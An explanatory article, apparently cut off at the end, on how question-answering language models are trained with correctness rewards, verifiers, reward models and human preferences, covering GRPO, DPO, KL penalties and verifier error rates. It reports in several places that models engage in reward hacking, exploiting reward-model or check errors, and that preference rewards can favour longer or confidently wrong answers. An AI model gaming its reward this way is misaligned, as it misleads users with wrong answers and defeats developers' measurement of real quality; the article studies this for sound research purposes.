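# Feedback signals for training question-answering systems: correctness rewards and human preference ratings

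## What is a feedback signal, and which ones are used to train question-answering systems?

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Almost every such system is now a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write a reply piece by piece. After this first stage of training, the model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions well, so developers train it further, and much of this later training uses feedback. A feedback signal is a judgement of an answer that training can use to change the model. The judgement may come from a program that compares the answer with a known one, a paid annotator who chooses between two answers, a second model that predicts the annotator's choice, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. These sources can disagree even about a simple factual question, and models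 trained on different sources learn to answer differently.

A language model can answer from memory (what it absorbed from its training text), from a passage the user supplies, or from search results. Chatbots combine these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a fast mode in which the chatbot answers from retrieved documents and a slower "thinking" mode in which the model calls the search tool, repeatedly if needed. A model that is good at one method may not be good at another. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than OpenAI's GPT-5 from memory (63.2% against 55.8%) but fewer with a search tool (63.9% against 77.7%). The source of the answer also changes what counts as a good one. If the user asks for an answer based only on a supplied contract, a true statement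 that appears nowhere in the contract is a mistake.

### Showing an answer and scoring one

The simplest way to train a model to answer questions is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to make those answers more likely, without using a reward. Alternatively, they can have the model write its own answers and score them. The score is a number called the reward, and the goal of training is to raise the average reward. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a question. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that shifts this distribution towards answers with higher rewards.

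An example in *DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) shows why the difference matters. The system answered questions about a document by marking where the answer started and ended. Suppose the document has a sentence about the greatest teams in basketball history, and the stored answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". Marking only "Warriors" is also correct, but training on exact positions penalises it as heavily as marking "history". A score based on shared words gives "Warriors" partial credit and "history" none.

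In principle, scoring also lets a model outperform the people it learns from. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser. They collected about 6,000 human demonstrations of the task. They expected that imitation alone would not take the model far beyond human performance, so they also collected about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better. Their best system learned from the demonstrations, wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by a model trained to predict human preferences. Annotators preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. The margin is modest, and the researchers conceded that imitation alone might also have passed 50%, because the model could be less erratic than the people it copied.

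The two methods also use data differently. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, supervised fine-tuning usually goes over its examples once or twice, while training on correctness can revisit the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, with the model writing new answers each time. However, scoring can only reinforce a good answer if the model sometimes produces one. Xiong and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train on the word-overlap score alone, and kept the exact positions as a second objective.

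### Who judges, and what comes out

Five signals cover most of current practice.

| Signal | Who or what judges | What the judge sees | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference answer | A short program | The answer and the reference answer | 1 or 0, or a degree of word overlap |
| Verdict of a verifier | A program or a language model | The answer and usually the question and reference answer | Right or wrong, sometimes also "not attempted" |
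| Score of a reward model | A model trained on earlier preferences | The question and one answer | A number on a continuous scale |
| Annotator comparison | A paid person with instructions | Two answers to the same question | The better one, or a tie |
| User rating | The person who asked | One answer, in the middle of some task | Thumbs up, thumbs down or nothing |

A reference answer is one that developers have accepted as correct and stored with the question. A verifier is anything that decides whether an answer is correct. The crudest way to use the reference answer is to compare strings of text, but a language model can also serve as the verifier and accept more variation in wording. The grading instructions in *GACC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models condense long texts, require the grader to judge by meaning rather than by matching strings, and to mark a non-answer as incorrect.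 When such a verdict is used in training, it becomes a correctness reward, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Many questions have no single correct answer that can be stored and compared with a model's reply. In Lambert's examples, a program can check the sum of all primes below 20 by extracting the final number from the reply and comparing it with 77, but a request to explain opportunity cost has many acceptable answers, some clearer or more complete than others. For questions like the second, developers use preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. People are too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an unrated answer. Training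 against a reward learned in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Preference ratings don't always come directly from people. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built the reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. It judged each pair four times, with the answers randomly labelled A or B, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

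*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, points out that an automatic check gives the same score every time and takes almost no resources to run, whereas a reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. Reward hacking means exploiting such errors to raise the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. But no signal is always correct. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe an oracle that always gives the true verdict, call it unattainable, and treat both people and language models as error-prone approximations to it.

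### One question, four answers

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have a single answer. One of their examples asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. Here are four possible replies, adapted from the examples in the paper:

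- **Terse and right:** "Wout Weghorst"
- **Long and right:** "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game"
- **Confident and wrong:** "Virgil van Dijk, with a late header"
- **No answer:** "I don't know the answer to that question"

| Signal | Terse, right | Long, right | Confident, wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
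| Verifier with two verdicts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier with three verdicts | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Reward model with a taste for detail | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 4th |
| Annotator who checks sources | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| User who does not know the answer | Thumbs up | Thumbs up | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |

The entries for matching and the verifiers follow from their rules. The rankings for the reward model, the annotator and the user are invented for illustration, and a different annotator or reward model could well order the replies differently.

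The word-overlap score, F1, combines precision P (the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The long reply has ten words, two of which match, so P = 0.2, R = 1 and F1 = 0.33. The model loses two thirds of the reward for adding when the goals came. The wrong reply "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" scores higher, at 0.5, because two of its six words match. The grading rules of Wei and colleagues mark this reply incorrect because it contradicts the reference, and would do so even if the model had added that it was not sure about van Dijk.

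Reward models can err in the opposite direction by favouring longer answers. Lambert notes that in early RLHF systems, training on preferences made answers longer on average for marginal gains in the rankings. DeepSeek tried to prevent this in *DeepSeek-R1* by keeping the preferred and rejected answers in its data similar in length overall.

The signals differ most in how they score a hallucination, which is a false statement presented as fact (the reply about van Dijk), and an abstention ("I don't know"). Exact match, word overlap and the two-verdict verifier all give both replies zero, so a model trained on any of these loses nothing by guessing. A third verdict at least lets developers reward the two differently. The user in the table rewards the hallucination, understandably, because someone who has to ask who scored is in a poor position to notice that the answer is wrong.

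### Correctness, approval and usefulness

Three targets underlie the rankings: correctness, approval and usefulness. An answer is correct if it is true, or in practice if it agrees with the reference. It wins approval if the person judging likes it or prefers it to another answer. It is useful if it helps the person who asked do what they were trying to do. For example, including the times of the goals in an answer about a match helps someone writing a match report but is clutter for someone filling in a quiz sheet, though the answer is equally correct for both.

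A model can give truthful answers that are of little use. Nakano and colleagues tested their system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Of its answers, 75% were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. The remaining true answers, 21% of the total, stated nothing false but told the reader little, as "I have no comment" would.

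Which of two models is more accurate can depend on whether unanswered questions are counted. In the memory test run by Cheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 gave no definite answer to 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was right 64.3% of the time and o3 58.2%.

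Approval depends on who the judges are and what information they have. The annotators for *WebGPT* saw the model's quoted sources alongside each answer and considered accuracy, coherence and usefulness, but training used only their overall verdicts. A reward model trained on such verdicts cannot separate approval for accuracy from approval for other qualities. For a second test, the researchers removed the citations and gave new contractors minimal instructions. These contractors preferred the system's answers to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The researchers gave this more favorable result less weight, partly because factual accuracy is hard to assess without references.

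None of the five signals measures usefulness directly. A user's rating probably comes closest, since the user knows what the answer was for. But users tend to rate an answer when they read it, before they have relied on it and found out whether it is correct.

### From word overlap to human judges and back

In an early use of automatic scoring, Xiong and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model in 2017 with a reward based on word overlap with a reference answer. The benefit was small. Removing the reward lowered exact matches on their development questions by 0.7 percentage points. Word overlap suited answers that were phrases copied from a document, but once models could write whole paragraphs, there was often no single text to compare them with. Human comparisons took over from about 2021, and *WebGPT* was among the first systems to apply them to open-ended questions. The same approach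 was later used to train ChatGPT.

Correctness checks never quite disappeared, and they became prominent again in 2024. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name RLVR for a method that kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Their roughly 30,000 training prompts covered mathematics and following precise instructions, not factual questions. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported that R1-Zero, a model rewarded only for correct results and proper formatting, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. However, R1-Zero remained weak at writing and open-domain question answering. DeepSeek therefore brought back preference rewards for the finished R1, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that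 using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

Developers now combine the signals. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a system that checks accuracy with both fixed rules and a judge model, and adds a general reward model to score the quality of the answer. DeepSeek has since dropped the conventional reward model. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the model itself grades answers to tasks that are hard to verify, using rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. One reason for the shift, according to Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), is that a reward model's single score cannot show which qualities of an answer earned it.

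## What does reinforcement learning do with a right or wrong answer?

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how probable each answer is. Reinforcement learning changes these numbers. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the popular methods to one loop: pick some questions, have the model answer each one several times, label the answers good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the labeled answers.

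### One training step

For example, a model might give eight answers to the SimpleQA question about which Dutch player scored against Argentina, naming Wout Weghorst twice, Virgil van Dijk four times and Memphis Depay twice. Weghorst is correct, so a verifier gives those two answers a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The training program then computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the average for the question. It changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

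The table shows one such step in a toy model with three parameters, one score per name. Each name's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, and the step size is 1.

| Answer | Times given | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 25% | 39% |
| Virgil van Dijk | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 50% | 38% |
| Memphis Depay | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 25% | 22% |

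"Van Dijk" loses more than "Depay" because the model gave that answer more often. Steps in real training are far smaller than in this example. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and university partners, uses a step size of one millionth, with 16 answers to each of 512 questions per round.

The program never shows the model the name Weghorst. It can only reinforce an answer that the model already gives. Davis and Recht point out that no refinement of the method removes this limit unless the developers can supply correct answers themselves.

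### The policy gradient

The rule behind the update is the policy gradient, which Ronald Williams turned into the REINFORCE algorithm in 1992. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The average reward J is the sum of π(y|x) r(x, y) over all possible answers. Its gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest:

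∇J = average over sampled answers of [ r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x) ]

The term ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes answer y more probable. The program computes this direction for each sampled answer, multiplies it by the answer's reward, and averages the results. The formula follows from the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns a sum over every possible answer into an average that the program can estimate from a few samples.

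The reward enters the training expression only as a multiplier, so the program runs the same way whether the reward comes from a string comparison, a reward model or a person clicking a button. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same expression with a multiplier of 1 for every example, on answers the model didn't write.

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the simplest methods give every token of an answer the same multiplier. If a reply names the right player but the wrong minute, and the verifier checks only the name, the update makes the wrong minute more probable too. Rewarding each step separately can help. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, reports better results on mathematics from scoring each reasoning step than from scoring only the whole answer, but scoring steps required a reward model that could judge them.

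With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer contributes nothing to the gradient in the plain formula, so it loses probability only when right answers gain it. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, using the same number for every answer to a question. This does not change the average gradient, because probabilities sum to 1 and so ∇log π averages to zero, but it makes an estimate from a few samples less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

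Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method in early RLHF, gets its baseline from a second model trained to predict the reward. This model is typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second model and uses the average reward of the answers sampled for the same question as the baseline.

### How GRPO weighs rare successes and rare mistakes

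For answer i in a group, GRPO computes

advantage = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, two of the eight answers are right, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Rewarding a correct answer with 10 points instead of 1 would give the same advantages, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

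Mroueh (2025) gives the general formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If a fraction p of the answers is right, each right answer gets √((1−p)/p) and each wrong answer gets −√(p/(1−p)).

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
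| 8 | 0 | – |

Training adjusts the model strongly in response to a lone correct answer to a hard question or a lone mistake on an easy one. But the total adjustment is greatest when half the answers to a question are right. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) therefore tunes the difficulty of the training questions so that fewer of them give the model no signal.

It is less clear whether dividing by the standard deviation is a good idea. Davis and Recht show that it changes what training maximises. The plain formula maximises the probability p of a correct answer, averaged over the questions, while GRPO approximately maximises the average of arcsin(√p). Both functions rise with p, so the goal on any single question is the same, and only the relative weight given to each question differs. A small gain in p counts about ten times as much under GRPO as under the plain formula when p = 1%, and twice as much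 when p = 50%. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any rescaling to plain p.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has little experimental support. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that it had minimal impact on performance in mathematics. Some newer methods nevertheless give hard questions even more weight. The method in *ANCORA* (2026) divides by the group mean instead, so a single right answer among eight gets +7 rather than +2.65.

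### When every answer gets the same reward

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. Subtracting the mean then leaves zero, so GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from the group. This is harmless for a question the model has mastered, but it is a problem for a hard one. A model that is right 1% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups.

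Learning nothing from a group of all-wrong answers may be better than learning from it. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, REINFORCE makes every answer in such a group less likely, which Xiong and colleagues found could significantly harm the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, and averaged its accuracy over three mathematics tests. It reached 53.9% with REINFORCE, 56.3% with GRPO, and 56.4% with REINFORCE when they removed the all-right and all-wrong groups. They concluded that most of GRPO's benefit comes from ignoring all-wrong groups.

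*DAPO* discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples further questions until the batch is full. Adding this filter, after several other changes, raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The method can require a lot of sampling, though. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one right and one wrong answer to a question takes 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the probability of a right answer. That is 3 attempts at p = 50% and about 100 at p = 1%.

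The filter also narrows training to questions of middling difficulty, according to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which instead draws more samples for hard questions. For the hard questions that remain after filtering, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) calculates that the filter strengthens the average push against wrong answers far more than the push towards right ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) concludes that the filter adds computation without guaranteeing better results. So the eight-point gain in *DAPO* may not carry over to other models and data.

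### How far training moves the model

Nothing in the policy gradient stops the model from eventually putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Developers often restrain it with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The objective becomes

maximise: average reward − b × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's answers, and the weight b sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has an exact form:

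π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, gives each answer a probability equal to its starting probability times exp(reward/b), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers. This policy is best because the objective equals b log Z − b × KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the reward is 1 or 0, and b = 0.5. Right answers get a factor of exp(2) = 7.39 and wrong answers a factor of 1. The weights become 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the final share of right answers is 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65%. The share stops there because beyond that point the penalty would grow faster than the average reward. At 65% the penalty is 0.24, which leaves a net score of 0.41. A model that was always right would get a reward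 of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, for a net score of 0.20, no better than the untrained model's. A smaller b allows a larger increase in right answers. With b = 0.1, their share reaches 99.98%.

Dividing the reward by the standard deviation, which is 0.4 in this example, also has the same effect as cutting b from 0.5 to 0.2. Under Mroueh's version of the formula for GRPO, the model's success rate rises from 20% to 97% in a single round of ideal training. Mroueh also proves that over repeated rounds the success rate settles above the starting model's.

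The formula has no term for truth. Suppose the false reply about van Dijk also starts at 20%, and a reward model that scores confident answers highly gives it 1 and everything else 0. By the same arithmetic, the false reply rises to 65% and the correct one falls from 20% to 9%. RLHF and RLVR can use the same procedure and still produce different models, because the reward determines which answers become more likely.

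The formula describes ideal training, and real training may fall well short of it. With a 0/1 reward and b = 0.04, the weight used in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula would raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to nearly 1. But even with 64 samples per question, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the model would almost never write that answer during training, so the program would have nothing to reinforce.

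How much penalty a developer needs depends partly on the reward. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to stay near the starting model, along with keeping the answers varied. *DAPO* uses an automatic check of the final answer and drops the penalty altogether. Its developers expect a model that learns to reason at length to move far from where it began. Models can still exploit automatic checks, however. Mroueh notes that Lambert and colleagues saw reward hacking on checks of whether a reply followed instructions when the penalty was weak.

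### Training only on right answers

Developers can use simpler methods, which leave out either fresh samples or wrong answers.

| Method | Answers used in training | Effect on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct answers supplied by developers | None directly |
| Rejection sampling | The model's own correct answers | None directly, since the program discards it |
| Direct preference optimisation | Stored pairs of a better and a worse answer | Less probable relative to the better one |
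| GRPO | The model's own new answers, right and wrong | Less probable, if another answer in its group was right |

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model an answer it would never have produced, but it shows the model only what to write. Lambert's RLHF Book explains that RLHF also shows the model which kinds of answer to avoid.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effect of training on wrong answers as well as correct ones, using multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Fine-tuning the open model Mistral-7B on 6,615 correct answers raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely, but plausible wrong answers hardly became less likely. Hamdan and Yuret then trained a second copy on wrong answers. Picking the option that the first copy rated likely and the second rated unlikely raised accuracy to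 81%.

The model learned most from plausible wrong answers, such as "salt water" for the question "Which substance is a compound?" Irrelevant phrases were less useful, though even text from an unrelated test took accuracy to 70%. A few hundred wrong answers can hardly supply missing facts, so Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge and learned to separate it from plausible errors. Their two-copy method isn't reinforcement learning, and it only chooses between given options. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses a similar idea in training for open answers, with a separate model that writes wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

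Rejection sampling has the model write several answers and fine-tunes it on the correct ones. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, a basic version raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 23.6% to 52.3%, and a refined one reached 56.1%, almost level with GRPO's 56.3%. The refined version learned faster than GRPO at first, but the model's answers soon became less varied, which left it fewer alternatives to explore, and GRPO overtook it.

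The samples also become less useful as training continues if developers draw them all at the start. *DeepSeekMath* compared rejection sampling from the starting model with rejection sampling from the current one. The two methods performed about equally early on, when the models were still similar, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later. GRPO, which also penalises wrong answers, did better than both.

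*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on only their right answers with models trained on only their wrong ones. A mathematics problem counted as solved if at least one of a given number of attempts was correct. Training on right answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results with one attempt, but with more than eight attempts the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Training on wrong answers gave nearly the same improvement with one attempt, and the trained model did at least as well as the untrained one with up to 256 attempts. Qwen3-4B trained on wrong answers solved 94.0% of the problems in one test on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% when trained with GRPO.

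A model can improve even when training only penalizes its wrong answers, because lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to their existing values. This works well if the right answer is already a close second. If the model hasn't learned the fact, lowering the probability of one wrong name, such as van Dijk, may only make another, such as Depay, more likely.

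This result is hard to reconcile with the harm that Xiong and colleagues saw from groups in which every answer was wrong. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the discrepancy. Zhu and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems from one standard collection, while Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000, including some from international olympiads. A small model has fewer good alternatives on olympiad problems.

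### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the solution to the KL-penalised objective, by solving that formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = b log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + b log Z(x)

The last term is very hard to compute, because Z sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. That is enough if the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards, as the Bradley–Terry model of choice assumes. Call the preferred answer y⁺, the rejected one y⁻, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

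loss = −log σ( b log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − b log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. The pairs can come from human choices, or developers can use a verifier to pair a right answer with a wrong one. As with the earlier formula, the method raises the relative probability of whichever answer is labeled "preferred".

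DPO learns from bad answers, but in its original form only from a fixed collection of them. As the model changes, it may develop new mistakes that appear in none of the stored pairs, so training on those pairs won't correct them. The loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can decrease while both become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

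This seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO in summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In Xiong and colleagues' mathematics tests, even a version of DPO that collected new pairs from the model as it trained scored 48.8%, below the 52.3% for basic rejection sampling.

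## How can a program tell whether an answer is correct?

A model trained on correctness rewards learns to give whatever answers its verifier accepts. The verifier can mark a correct answer as wrong (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of these mistakes and found that rules for matching answers err mostly by false rejection, while language models err mostly by false acceptance. Developers who switch from rules to a language model for flexibility therefore often get fewer false rejections but more false acceptances.

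### Matching words

Exact match compares the reply with the reference answer after normalising both, usually by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and words like "the". "The Netherlands." then matches "netherlands", but "Holland" does not. Some developers accept any reply that contains the reference answer. This allows correct answers in full sentences, but also replies that name more than one candidate, such as "either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst".

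The word-overlap score F1 takes no account of what an answer means. Suppose the question is what adrenaline does to blood pressure, and the reference answer is "it raises blood pressure". The wrong answer "it lowers blood pressure" shares three of its four words with the reference, so precision and recall are both 0.75 and

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75

The correct answer "blood pressure goes up" shares only two of four words with the reference answer and scores 0.5. If a model gave both answers, training on this reward would favour the wrong one.

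*Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, tested a similar reward on school mathematics. The reward was the number of words the two texts shared, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The trained model got 41.7% of test questions right, down from 43.4% before training. Training with an all-or-nothing match instead raised accuracy to 57.2%.

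### Comparing mathematical answers

The same number can be written in many ways, so verifiers for mathematics try to check an answer's mathematical meaning as well as its text. A typical verifier extracts the final answer from the reply and compares it with the reference as text, then as a number within a small tolerance, and finally as a formula, using an algebra program to test whether the two are equivalent. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" fail the first comparison but pass the second.

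In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four verifiers on rewritten versions of 4,990 reference answers. The rewrites could not change an answer's meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the verifiers were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed roughly half the time. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end could get a correct answer rejected. Difficult algebra was rarely the cause.

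Xin also found that one verifier accepted some wrong answers because it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. It accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, and it caught off-by-one errors only when the answer was smaller than that.

Models don't produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions, so these percentages are a poor guide to error rates in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on replies that models had written. When the verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average. Such a verifier may reject "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours". The verifiers missed more correct answers from stronger models, and on general science questions they recognised fewer than 60% of correct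 answers.

### Using a language model as the verifier

A language model can recognise "NaCl" as sodium chloride without a rule for it. Judging a reply is also easier than answering the question, because the model only has to compare it with the reference answer.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench* to measure how reliable such verdicts are. They took reasoning questions from 41 sources, collected answers from 22 models, and had at least two people judge each answer considered for the test, with a third settling disagreements. The test has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. For a harder version, they had five strong models judge a large pool of answers and selected from those on which the models split three to two. Of the 1,000 answers in this version, 709 are wrong.

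| Verifier | Numbers | Short text | All answers | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 83.6% | 8.6% | 45.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 57.6% | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| Rejecting everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70.9% |

The rule-based verifier does worse overall than a program that rejects everything, probably because the test counts it as an error when the verifier cannot interpret an answer. On the hard version of the test, even GPT-4o barely beats that program. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

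Models judge answers much more accurately when they are given a reference answer. Without one, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Even with one, models often misjudged answers with several values, for example by rejecting a correct list because its items were in a different order.

A separate test also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Models fine-tuned as verifiers were generally more accurate than general-purpose ones when both saw only the final answer and had to give a verdict immediately. The best reached 89% overall and 96% in chemistry. But the specialised models tended to fail to recognise correct answers with unusual wording, while the general-purpose ones were more likely to accept wrong answers.

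### Training on exam questions and web answers

Su and colleagues wanted to extend RLVR to subjects such as medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics. They removed the multiple-choice options from 638,000 college exam questions, so that the model had to write its own answers. Only 45.4% of the reference answers in their multi-subject data were single words or expressions that rules could check fairly easily.

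The final version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier with 7 billion parameters for these questions. A model answered 40,000 questions four times each, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B marked the 160,000 replies right or wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned the verifier to reproduce these verdicts. As the reward, they used either the verifier's yes-or-no verdict or the probability it gave to "yes". With the second method, a 70% probability of "yes" gives a reward of 0.7.

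| Training of the question-answering model | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1% |
| Exact match as reward | 24.2% |
| 7B verifier, yes or no | 27.3% |
| 7B verifier, probability | 31.2% |

The gap between the 7B verifier and rule-based rewards widened with more training data. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rule-based rewards. On a noisier collection of questions and answers from the web, the verifier beat rule-based rewards by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the reinforcement learning method.

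This evidence is weaker because the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, was used to train the verifier and to grade the final tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what that model accepts, although its verdicts agreed closely with people's on a sample of 500 answers.

The verifier needed fine-tuning. When the researchers used an ordinary 7B model's probabilities as the reward, accuracy fell to 10.9%, below that of the untrained model. They suggest that small models often give correct answers too low a probability, even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right. The reference answers averaged about four words, and longer answers may need rubrics or a check of each claim.

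### When the reference answer is the problem

Even a program that compares answers perfectly will misgrade them if its stored answer is wrong. In 2020 the correct number of known moons of Saturn was 82, but by March 2025 astronomers had raised it to 274. A verifier that still stored 82 would penalise a model for answering 274. Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" could be answered with Spain (women's football), South Africa (men's rugby) or Australia (men's cricket), and a verifier that stores only one of these answers will reject the other two.

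Programs that compare answers with a reference can often mark correct answers wrong. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise in their survey, collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. Either the reference was incomplete or the check had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. When the reference itself was wrong, rechecking it was the only remedy in the survey that worked. Developers can also add a date to questions whose answers change over time, or store several acceptable answers.

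### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFree, a method that rewards a model without judging whether its answer is correct. The model writes out its reasoning, and the program then puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer at that point.

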